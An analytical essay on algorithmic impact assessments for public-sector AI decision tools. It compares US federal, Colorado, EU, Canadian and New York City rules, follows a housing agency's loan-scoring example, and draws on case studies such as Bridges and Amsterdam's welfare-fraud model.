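*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-22, covers purchases by US federal agencies. When an agency expects a high-impact use, it must tell bidders what documentation it will require. This should include enough descriptive information to complete the impact assessment. The rules apply to contracts from solicitations issued since the end of September 2025, and to later extensions of older contracts.

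M-25-22 is strongest on testing. Contracts must let an agency evaluate the system regularly, for instance every quarter, and the vendor must provide the necessary access and time. The agency must use its own test data, which should resemble real cases and be inaccessible to the vendor. A contract may not stop staff from sharing the results within the agency. These terms are probably more useful than a longer questionnaire, because an agency that can test a product depends less on the vendor's description of it.

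M-25-22 has weaker terms on updates, under which agencies should "consider" requiring vendors to give notice before adding new AI features. It also does not cover common commercial products with some AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text.

A later memorandum, M-26-04, sets a minimum for large language models. In Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, agencies must request four things:

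- the acceptable use policy;
- a summary document, or "card", about the model, system or data;
- guides for users;
- a way for users to send feedback.

Agencies must also request information about models built into other software. They may ask for more, such as bias test results or details of a reseller's changes to the model, but should avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable. Vought acknowledges that what a reseller can supply depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

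M-26-04 is meant to keep federal language models truthful and politically neutral, so the documents it calls for will only partly serve an impact assessment. A model card might report scores on general tests but contain nothing about loan applicants. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the Office of Management and Budget extends it. Agencies have been turning the memorandum into their own purchasing rules. The Department of Energy (2026), for example, has issued department-wide documentation standards and contract safeguards.

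From 1 January 2027, Colorado's SB 26-189 requires developers to give deployers technical documentation that covers intended and known harmful uses, categories of training data, known limitations and risks, and instructions for monitoring and human review. Developers must also supply the information deployers need for their own notices to consumers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the law does not require anyone to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Baker Botts, another law firm, says developers may announce updates in public release notes if they alert each deployer directly.

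This list does not mention accuracy figures or results for different groups. A developer that knows of a gap between groups would presumably have to disclose it as a known limitation, but one that never looked would have nothing to disclose. Article 13 is better because it always requires an accuracy figure.

Colorado divides liability by fault, which gives developers another reason to write instructions. As Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* explains, liability for unlawful discrimination depends largely on whether the customer kept to the intended or documented use. Contract terms that shift liability for one party's own discrimination to the other are generally void. A developer could respond by testing its product more thoroughly. It could also define the intended use so narrowly that most lenders fall outside it, for example by excluding everyone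 with a short credit history. A lender should therefore check that the documentation covers its applicants.

The details are not yet settled. Colorado's Department of Law published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026 and held a hearing on 26 October. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties under them (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). EPIC and other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

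### What caseworkers need to know

A busy caseworker will not read the vendor's instructions, so someone has to turn them into training and short on-screen guidance. Under Article 14(4) of the AI Act, the provider must supply the system in a way that lets its human overseers understand its limits, interpret or disregard its output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

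In the US, Vought requires periodic training and assessment for people who operate high-impact AI. The training should be specific to the system and how the agency uses it. A general course on AI bias would not qualify, and caseworkers would not learn from it which scores to doubt.

The housing agency has one hour for training before launch. It gives each caseworker six closed files with their scores, including two from people with short credit histories whom caseworkers had wrongly refused. The caseworkers decide all six and then see what the second reader decided. They are likely to remember getting a file wrong longer than they remember a slide about automation bias.

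The screen then shows this message next to a low score:

> Short credit history: this score is less reliable. Read the whole file. Before you refuse, phone the applicant and ask for bank statements. Date of call: ____

The message appears only on the files it applies to, which should be about 36 of the 132 that caseworkers read in November. If it appeared on every file, caseworkers would soon stop noticing it. The senior caseworker checks the date field each month, because the warning alone does not show whether anyone followed it.

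The training and the message will not help much if managers judge caseworkers by the number of files they close, because departing from the score requires time to work out the reasons and accepting it does not. The "support" in Article 26(2) should therefore include enough time to disagree with the model.

### What applicants are told

Affected people receive the least information. Article 26(11) of the AI Act requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people to inform them that they are subject to the system. It does not require deployers to mention error rates or known weaknesses. Article 86 also gives people whom a decision significantly affects a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation concerns the person's own case, so it could be accurate without mentioning that the model works less well for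 people like them.

The AI Act gives a refused applicant no right to a new decision by a person, but the GDPR does for significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The agency's caseworkers decide all refusals, but they often give the low score as their main reason, so the agency should assume that the right might apply.

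US federal agencies must offer people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. They may extend an existing appeals process to cover AI, and should not burden people unnecessarily. However, none of the seven minimum practices in M-25-21 requires an agency to tell people that it used AI, so someone could appeal a refusal without knowing that AI was involved.

Colorado's notices are more detailed. The lender must explain an adverse outcome within 30 days, including the tool's role in the decision. According to Greenberg Traurig, the consumer can then request details such as the system's name, version and developer and the sources of personal data, as far as the developer has passed these on. The consumer has a right to correct the data, but not the score itself. A human reviewer must have the authority to change the decision, and must look at the primary evidence rather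 than simply defer to the tool.

A smaller loan would probably count as an adverse outcome in Colorado, but a request for more documents probably would not. Applicants could therefore go three weeks without heating, the harm they raised with the housing agency, and receive no notice. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law.

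The housing agency prints its first notice on both the online and the paper form:

> We use a computer score to help decide applications. It estimates how likely you are to repay. If your score is high, we approve the loan. If it is low, a caseworker reads your application and decides. A low score does not mean we will refuse you. The score is less reliable for people with little record of borrowing, so we may phone you to ask for bank statements.

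The team hesitated over the last sentence because it might discourage people with short credit histories from applying. It asked the six people who came to the evening meetings to read a draft. Two thought a computer would refuse them, so the team added the sentence about low scores.

The refusal letter raises a harder question. The assessment gives wrongful refusals per 100 applicants, but someone who has just been refused needs to know how often refusals are wrong. In November the agency expects about 47 refusals, and its tests suggest that a second caseworker would approve about 17 of them. The team therefore proposes this text, below the reason for the refusal:

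> When we tested our process, a second caseworker would have approved about one in three of the applications we refused. You can phone us to ask for a second caseworker to read yours, and we will answer within five working days.

No law discussed here requires the agency to print that figure, and the director at first wants to remove it. A review takes about three hours, and the caseworkers have 26 hours to spare in November, enough for eight reviews. Without the figure, fewer people would ask for a review, and most of those who did would be used to arguing with officials. The director keeps the figure and pays a retired caseworker to do reviews until the end of the winter.

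## Which records go to regulators and the public?

The housing agency has told caseworkers and applicants what they need to know, but most of its assessment is still in its own files. An organisation can keep such records internally, give them to a regulator on request, submit them to a regulator without being asked, or publish them. Access on request is limited because a regulator usually has to suspect a problem before it knows what to ask for.

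| Record | Who holds it | Access | How long to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: drafts and meeting notes | Deployer | Internal | No period in the AI Act |
| EU: technical documentation | Provider | On request | 10 years after the system reaches the market or enters service |
| EU: automatic logs | Provider or deployer, whichever controls them | On request | At least six months |
| EU: completed FRIA template | Deployer | Filed | No period in Article 27 |
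| EU: DPIA | Organisation responsible for the data | On request; filed if a high risk would remain | No period in Article 35 |
| EU: summaries of the FRIA and DPIA | Public-authority deployer | Published, except for policing, migration and border uses | No period; must stay up to date |
| Canada: final questionnaire results | Federal department | Published | No period in the Treasury Board's guidance |
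| US: impact assessment | Federal agency | On request, from the White House budget office | No period in M-25-21 |
| US: waivers | Federal agency | Filed; summary published | No period in M-25-21 |
| California: risk assessment | Business | On request | As long as the processing continues, or five years after the assessment if that is later |
| California: yearly statement about assessments | Business | Filed | No separate period |

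The gaps in the last column mean that an impact assessment may no longer exist when someone challenges a decision. If an applicant challenges a 2028 refusal in 2031, the vendor must still have its technical documentation, but the agency may have deleted its FRIA unless national archive law required it to keep a copy. The regulator's copy may be gone too, because Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to delete the data they collect once they no longer need it.

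Six months is also a short time to keep logs. If the agency deleted November's scores in May, it could not examine them at its September review. But the GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. The agency decides to keep logs for two years, and every version of the assessment until five years after it stops using the model.

### Filing and inspection in the EU

Article 27(3) requires a deployer, after completing its FRIA, to notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the completed official template. It sets no deadline, and the deployer need not wait for a reply, so the housing agency could arguably launch its model before sending the template. For a bank, the authority is normally its financial supervisor, which may have more expertise in loan losses than in discrimination.

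Article 36 of the GDPR requires an organisation to consult the data protection authority before it starts processing if its data protection impact assessment shows that a high risk would remain. If the authority thinks the processing would break the law, it has up to eight weeks to give written advice. It can take six more weeks in complex cases and can pause this period while it waits for information. It can also ban the processing. However, the organisation rates the remaining risk itself, so one that wants to avoid a delay has a reason to rate it below high.

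The housing agency's data protection officer concludes that no high risk remains after the retraining and the bank statements. The officer would probably have reached a different conclusion about the model as delivered, and a consultation that began in September could then have lasted into December.

Under the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, market surveillance authorities can demand a provider's full documentation and its training, validation and testing data where they need them. They can see source code only if they need it to assess conformity and have found other tests insufficient. If an investigation stalls because an authority lacks information about a general-purpose model, the AI Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days.

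Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documents about systems listed in Annex III. Under the original Act, they requested documents directly and informed the market surveillance authority. Since the July amendment, they ask that authority, which must get any documents it doesn't have from the provider or deployer. This spares companies duplicate requests, but an equality body looking into the loan model now depends on how quickly another authority acts. If the documents are not enough, the body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system. The body also keeps any powers it has under other laws.

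Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them, or 10 days if someone has died. If an incident involves a breach of fundamental rights, the authority that receives the report must inform the bodies that protect those rights. Both must protect trade secrets and security interests, so they must withhold much of what they read from the public.

### The EU's public database

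Most of the EU database of high-risk systems will be open to the public. A provider must register a system listed in Annex III before putting it on the market, and a public authority must register its own use. If the provider has not registered the system, the authority may not use it. Under Section C of Annex VIII, the authority enters its contact details, a link to the provider's entry, a summary of the FRIA's findings and a summary of the DPIA.

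The Act does not specify what these summaries must contain. One authority could give error rates for each group, while another could write that it found no significant risks. The provider's entry may be more useful because it includes the instructions for use. Anyone will be able to read the loan vendor's warning about short credit histories, along with its figures.

Private deployers do not have to register. A bank that scores borrowers must send its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to its regulator, but borrowers may never learn that it exists.

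Under Article 49(4), database entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open, and they omit both summaries. A police force must still send its completed FRIA template to the market surveillance authority, so the regulator gets the findings. The public cannot see any of the database entry, including the fact that the force uses the system.

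### Canada, US federal agencies and California

Canada is the most open of these jurisdictions. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) required departments to publish their assessments before launch, with a transition period until April 2024 for existing systems. Privacy officials check the results before departments post them on the Open Government Portal in English and French. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires departments to publish only the final results, so outsiders may never see the answers from the design stage.

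US federal agencies do not have to publish their impact assessments. Vought requires most of them to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, though the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Agencies must also publish a summary, with reasons, of each waiver and each decision that a use presumed to be high-impact is not. They report waivers to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days.

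The public therefore gets an explanation when an agency avoids a safeguard, but not when it completes an assessment and accepts the risk. Publishing the exceptions is sensible because agencies may be tempted to overuse them. But anyone who wants to see how an agency justified a risky system would have to file a freedom-of-information request, and the agency might withhold parts of the answer.

A business in California must file information about its risk assessments with the state's privacy agency, but not the assessments themselves. The filing gives the number of assessments the business carried out and the kinds of processing and personal information they covered. A senior manager declares under penalty of perjury that the information is true. Filings for assessments from 2026 and 2027 are due by 1 April 2028, and filings for each later year are due by 1 April of the following year. The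 privacy agency or the attorney general can demand the full assessments, which the business must supply within 30 days.

### What one published assessment reveals

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, an undated 20-page record, covers a model that sorts recalculations of unemployment benefits. New information, such as an employer's record of someone's job, can change what a claimant should have received. The department has had about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and more than 1.7 million during the pandemic. The model predicts whether the benefit on an older claim would rise, fall or stay the same, so the department can close the "no change" cases and let officers work on the others.

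An outsider can learn from this record that the model is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. Staff check a random sample of the "no change" cases, and officers recalculate if a claimant inquires. The worst case the department identifies is that the model marks a claim as "no change" when the claimant is entitled to more money. The department also admits that it did no gender-based analysis of the data, that it consulted nobody outside the federal government, and that the system cannot produce reasons for its outputs.

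The main accuracy figure is harder to use, because an outsider cannot tell from it how many people might lose money. According to the department, the model is 90% accurate at identifying claims where the benefit should stay the same. This could mean that of every 100,000 claims marked "no change", 10,000 are marked wrongly, with some of the errors in the claimant's favour. Or it could mean that the model finds 90% of the claims that should stay the same, which would not show how many other claims it wrongly marks "no change".

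Other important facts are missing. The department has a process for testing the data for bias but has not made that information public. It gives no error rates for different groups, no results from the random checks and no list of the data fields the model uses. It answers six questions with the same paragraph about reducing the backlog, including one on why the effects on rights and equality would be small, which the paragraph does not explain. It also states that the system connects to other IT systems and, in another answer, that the system's information stays in a closed system with no such connections, which is hard to reconcile.

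The department rated the model at Level I, which at the time did not require notifying claimants. If the model wrongly closed a person's claim, they would have had little reason to inquire, and this record is one of the few places where they could have learned about the model.

### The case for and against publication

Supporters of publication argue that outsiders can find mistakes and compare systems. The benefits record supports the first claim, since a reader with no special access can spot the ambiguous accuracy figure, the copied answers and the apparent contradiction. But readers can check only what a department writes down, and they can't use this record to test whether the model treats older claimants worse.

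Comparison also works to some extent. The immigration department, IRCC, used the same version of the form for two tools that sort work-permit applications and automatically approve applicants' eligibility in simple cases. In IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), their raw score is 52, against 30 for the benefits model. A reader can trace the whole difference of 22 points:

- 7 points because IRCC's work attracts intense public scrutiny and the stakes are very high;
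- 4 because the tools make assessments that require judgement;
- 4 because a different part of the department uses them from the one that developed them;
- 7 from smaller differences, such as more sensitive data.

The comparison also shows a weakness in the scoring. Both departments chose "little to no impact", worth one point, for all five questions about effects on people and the environment. For the benefits model, 18 of the 30 points came from questions about data. Comparisons across versions of the form are less reliable because the questions and maximum scores have changed.

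Outsiders follow these assessments. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024), from the World Privacy Forum, describes how the Canadian process had changed and which departments had used it. When a parliamentary question in 2023 covered compliance with the directive, the immigration department could answer with a list of seven published assessments and their impact levels (IRCC, *CIMM*, 2023).

Trade secrets are a weak reason to withhold a whole assessment. The benefits record names the type of model without giving a competitor anything to copy. That case is easy because the department developed the model itself, but agencies can also publish assessments of software they buy. The Open Government Portal lists an assessment by Canada's federal police of Griffeye, a commercial tool they use to classify images of child sexual exploitation. In the EU, the instructions for use will already make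 public much of what a vendor might want to hide.

Security is a stronger reason to withhold records, but it justifies less secrecy than its supporters sometimes suggest. IRCC withholds the rules in its work-permit tools, and the spreadsheets officers receive, to protect the immigration system. Applicants who knew the exact rules could shape their applications to get automatic approval of their eligibility. But the same rules also determine which applications go to officers as "complex". The department reasons that the tools do no harm because they never refuse anyone, but outsiders cannot check whether the tools send some groups to a slower queue more often. As the department describes them, its quality checks test whether officers agree with the automatic approvals, which would not reveal simple applications wrongly treated as complex.

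The department could withhold the rules and still publish how often each group gets automatic approval. It has already released a separate study, IRCC's *Gender-Based Analysis Plus*, of a similar tool's effects on different groups. The form is little help here because, although the department keeps the rules from the public, it answered "no" to whether the algorithm would be "a (trade) secret" and so scored no points for secrecy.

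Canadian practice also casts doubt on the EU's blanket exclusion. Besides the police assessments, the Open Government Portal lists the border agency's assessment of a reporting app that uses facial recognition. Some of these tools might not be high-risk in the EU, but Canada's agencies found something they could safely publish about each of them. The EU would do better to let authorities withhold particular details than to omit every summary.

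The third objection is that people write less candidly if they expect the public to read their answers. The Canadian records are consistent with this. The benefits department saw "no trade-offs" between claimants' interests and the programme's objectives, although its own worst case is a claimant who loses money so that the department can clear its backlog. But without unpublished assessments to compare, we can't tell whether publication caused this answer. The team may instead have been short of time, as the copied paragraph suggests.

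The type of question seems to matter more. The benefits department's most revealing answers were to yes-or-no questions, such as whether it had analysed the data by gender, and its least useful were explanations in its own words. A public form should therefore ask many specific questions and require numbers where possible, because it is harder to be vague about an error rate than about "fairness". Early doubts and disagreements can stay in internal notes, as long as the regulator can request them.

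### What the housing agency publishes

The agency sends its completed template to the market surveillance authority before launch. For the database, it first drafts a single sentence stating that it has "identified and mitigated risks to applicants". The statistician who reviewed the assessment objects that any agency could write this about any system. The second draft is more useful:

> We use a computer score to help decide repair loans. In a test on 1,000 past applications, caseworkers wrongly refused 5 in 100 people with short credit histories and 4 in 100 other applicants. The true gap between the two groups may be as high as 4 in 100. We expect about 100 wrongful refusals a year, compared with about 125 under our old process. Anyone we refuse can ask for a second caseworker.

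The director worries that a newspaper will report only the 100 wrongful refusals. That could happen, but the comparison with the old process is the agency's best defence, and the figure would look worse if it came out through a records request. The statistician asks the agency to add another caution to its website, that the old and new figures come from different sets of files, so part of the improvement may be due to chance.

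The agency also publishes the full assessment on its website, with the statistician's comments. It removes the details of how the vendor's formula weighs each answer. It also removes the notes from the evening meetings, because neighbours might recognise the six people who attended. It leaves in the cut-off because applicants do not see their scores and could do little with it.

The debt-advice charity reads the draft and notices that the summary leaves out waiting times, the six guests' main complaint. The agency adds the share of low-scoring applicants who wait more than 14 days for a decision and will update the figure every September.

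## Do impact assessments change what organisations do?

Impact assessments sometimes change what organisations do, but there is little good evidence on how often. An organisation can skip an assessment, do it badly, or do it well and ignore the result. Most available figures cover only whether organisations comply at all, which is the easiest to count.

### Do organisations carry them out?

After M-25-21's April 2026 deadline for high-impact AI, FedScoop read the AI inventories of 28 US federal agencies and asked the agencies what they had done (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*).

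| Agency | What it reported or published |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | One high-impact use, with all safeguards in place |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but listed the independent review as unfinished |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
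| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| National Science Foundation, Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Small Business Administration | Identified no high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | No updated inventory and no reply |

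The last row does not prove a breach, because an agency may have completed its assessments without updating its inventory. But that row includes Homeland Security, whose agents photograph people and identify them with a face-matching app called Mobile Fortify. The public therefore has the least information about some of the uses with the greatest effect on people's rights.

Reclassification is harder to judge. The Energy Department's two reclassified uses were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, at a national laboratory. An office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone, so the new label may well be right. But relabelling a use also ends the duty to assess it, so an agency can comply without completing an assessment.

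Some inventories were also very late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that the Small Business Administration complied with the inventory law only in spring 2026, FedScoop reported. The Small Business Administration had used machine learning since at least 2021, when it deployed a tool against fraud in pandemic loan programmes. Even an up-to-date inventory would not let outsiders read the assessments. The Labor Department keeps its completed forms in a "secure repository", according to FedScoop's account of its compliance plan.

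Canada requires departments to publish their assessments, but measuring coverage also takes a list of the systems they should have assessed. When the Government of Canada compiled its first AI register in 2025, it used access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions as well as published assessments. The assessments alone were evidently an incomplete record of the government's AI. Departments may still have followed the rules, because the directive does not cover every AI system.

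For *AVG Onderzoek*, a report for the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom, Bagchi (2025) asked the ten largest Dutch cities for their DPIAs and other assessments of algorithms that profile people or detect fraud. Four cities supplied documents, covering 11 algorithms in total. Two said they used no such algorithms, and three responded too late or sent nothing. Tilburg had no assessments, although Bagchi says some of its algorithms fell within the request.

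These numbers are too small and incomplete to give a compliance rate, but they show that some large cities struggled even to list their own systems. Rotterdam had entered 18 algorithms in the voluntary national register, while the city's audit office counted at least 60 advanced and possibly risky ones.

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a yearly bias audit, which compares how often people of different races and sexes pass the screening. The audit is much narrower than an impact assessment, but here too the organisation largely decides for itself whether the duty applies. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants.

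The 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer might use no such tool, or might have decided that its tool falls outside the definition, which depends on how much weight staff give the score. Two employers with the same software can therefore have different duties. Researchers can count the employers that comply but not those that don't, and *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem.

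In a December 2025 audit, staff of the New York state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city's enforcement agency had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The auditors called the city's enforcement "ineffective" and criticised its handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, says it expects this because the city has promised to adopt most of the recommendations.

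### Are the assessments any good?

The best-known legal test of an assessment's quality is the English case *Bridges*. South Wales Police had completed a DPIA for its use of live face recognition to compare people in public places with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged this use in court. The lower court accepted the DPIA in 2019, but the Court of Appeal found it deficient in August 2020.

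The DPIA started from the mistaken assumption that the police were not infringing the right to private life. The Court of Appeal held that they were, because the rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to use the cameras. The DPIA had therefore not properly assessed the risks to people's rights or the measures needed against them. A long and careful assessment can still fail because of one wrong legal premise, though judges disagreed about whether this one had failed.

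The court also held that the police had breached their equality duty because they had never tried to satisfy themselves that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons, which the judges understood but did not accept as an excuse for the police. The court did not find that the software was biased. The police later had the National Physical Laboratory test newer software for differences between groups, and a better assessment could have prompted such testing years earlier.

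The Dutch documents have similar weaknesses. Some assessments gave no legal basis for processing people's data, and others gave only a very general one. For a project against organised crime, Utrecht cited a broad duty to maintain public order to justify processing data on debts, schooling and family members. In notes on an anti-poverty project, Amsterdam officials admitted they were still looking for a legal basis. The GDPR requires organisations to seek their data protection officer's advice on a DPIA, but Bagchi often could not tell what the officer had advised, or sometimes whether anyone had asked for advice.

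Bits of Freedom campaigns on these issues and deliberately asked about the most intrusive algorithms, but the national audit office was also critical. For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) checked nine algorithms against basic requirements for governance, data, privacy, IT security and ethics. According to the Dutch edition, three passed and six did not. The auditors chose the nine by risk, so the results do not show that two-thirds of all government algorithms would fail.

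*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined the quality of the New York audits, using 44 reports that contained 116 audits. The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8. US regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination.

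Most reported ratios were above 0.8. But 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and a few lacked it for most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question. Under that assumption, which they acknowledge is extreme, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others, 28% would still be below 0.8.

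Some audits provided almost no evidence about real hiring. Employers may use test data when they have too little of their own, and some auditors used randomly generated scores. Others pooled data from several employers, so a company could publish an audit that included data from few or none of its own applicants.

Gerchick and colleagues also found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, although the law requires a new audit every year for tools still in use. Some of the other employers may have stopped using their tools. A similar count for Canada would be useful, because its departments choose their own review dates and their published assessments can be as unclear as the one for unemployment benefits.

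### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam assessed and tested an AI system more thoroughly than most cities would, and then dropped it. The city began designing the system, called Smart Check, in 2019 to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records or visit homes unannounced, and an investigation can delay payments. More than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing.

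Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and earlier benefits, to calculate a risk score. It was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. Amsterdam hoped it would flag fewer people but more of those who warranted investigation, and projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The article republished an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

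The Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry for *Researchworthiness* lists a DPIA, a human rights assessment, an AI impact assessment and a security scan. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop, because the model would affect people's fundamental rights without adding much value. Only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so the council thought it disproportionate to profile everyone. It also objected to treating age as a sign of risk. The city removed age and some other variables but continued with the project.

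The developers then ran the model on applications from the previous year, and investigators rechecked those it flagged. The rechecks had no consequences for the applicants. The table combines figures from the Pulitzer Center and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which explains the analysis.

| | First version | After correction | Live pilot |
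|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly flagged, by nationality | Non-Dutch applicants 30% more likely than Dutch; non-Western almost twice as likely as Western | Western and non-Western almost equal | Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, by sex | Men 14% more likely | Gap remained | Women 22% more likely |
| Accuracy compared with caseworkers | No figure | 20% better in internal tests | About the same |

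The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the opposite of the bias in the first version of the model.

Whether the first version was biased against foreigners depended on the measure. It wrongly flagged about 18 of every 100 non-Dutch applicants and 14 of every 100 Dutch ones. But of the people it flagged, 33% of the non-Dutch and 40% of the Dutch were flagged wrongly. The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise wrongful flags per 100 applicants. The housing agency does the same with wrongful refusals.

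To correct the model, developers changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others. They did the reverse for the remaining cases. The difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost vanished. But the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and this gap, which the city had not checked for, grew.

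In spring and summer 2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications. The training data may partly explain this, since more than half of the past cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags. The reason the bias had reversed is less clear.

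The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, reporting that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The reporters' accounts also conflict with each other on whether caseworkers judged the same applications during the pilot. If the model fully replaced the caseworkers, as Lighthouse Reports states, nobody could compare it with them directly, and neither claim about performance is very secure.

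The bias results may also be "inconclusive". Suppose the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. If the rate for women was 22% higher, it would be about 12%, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in six. At higher error rates, the same 22% difference would be less likely to arise by chance.

The project manager wanted another twelve months of testing, but Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser to the city, recommended ending the project. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. The city council agreed in April 2024.

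Smart Check was stopped by a live test and an official who required the model to be shown to be fair. The written assessments had not stopped it, and the Participation Council had only changed its variables. But the bias tests and monitoring grew out of the same effort to assess the model, so the assessment deserves some credit. Rotterdam, which later suspended a similar model, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately.

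Politics also mattered. A national fraud-detection system had contributed to false accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and the Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Groot Wassink later told the council that he would have found it hard to justify a model with enormous bias. An equally good assessment might have had less effect in a city with no recent scandal.

Applicants did not clearly benefit either. Amsterdam went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased, and it has postponed a promised report on their bias several times. According to the city's documents, 95% of applications were unclear or incomplete. Bagchi reasonably asks why the city did not fix that problem, which might have made profiling unnecessary. The city could have tested this at little expense by comparing profiling with a better application form early on.

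The public Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally and judges applications better than staff do. The entry does not include the pilot's results.

### When good advice changes nothing

In Breda, another Dutch city, officials combined data to look for fraud and organised crime in poor neighbourhoods, and then made intrusive home visits. The city had no legal basis for this and went ahead against the advice of its data protection officer. According to Bagchi, it later told the news site Follow the Money that it had known it lacked a legal basis.

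In *Bridges*, the Welsh case, the assessment reached the wrong conclusion, and a better-trained assessor might have helped. A better form or more training would probably have changed nothing in Breda, where the internal reviewer was right but had no power to stop the city. The Participation Council in Amsterdam could also only advise.

### Box-ticking, cost and self-assessment

*An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) explains why such failures are likely. Regulators need firms' cooperation because only the firms know their systems well. This gives firms discretion over what to examine and how to describe it, and they will tend to use that discretion to serve their usual priorities, such as avoiding liability and making a profit. Firms that are required to consider harm can then end up just producing a document that satisfies their legal department.

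Under New York's law, an employer that fails to publish its audit risks a fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Publishing an unfavourable audit may provide evidence for discrimination lawsuits, which could cost the employer much more. *Null Compliance* points out that employers therefore have a strong incentive not to find out what an audit would show.

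Selbst distinguishes two purposes of impact assessments: making firms consider harm early, and creating records that regulators and the public can learn from. He expects the first to be hard to achieve fully in the short term, but thinks the second can succeed even if many firms comply imperfectly. Over time, assessments might also help change what engineers regard as good work.

The evidence supports his argument about records fairly well. New York's audits are poor guides to bias, but outsiders used them to find out how much data was missing and which rules the city should change. Reporters could trace Smart Check's errors because Amsterdam gave them the code and test results. But the public learns nothing from records kept in a secure repository, so the argument is much stronger for regimes that require publication.

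Industry's main objection is cost, which also featured in Colorado's repeal. The objection has some merit. A small firm needs much the same expertise as a large one but has fewer customers to pay for it, and an assessment that nobody acts on is a waste. The Catalan trials suggest that the basic work can be modest, though testing costs more.

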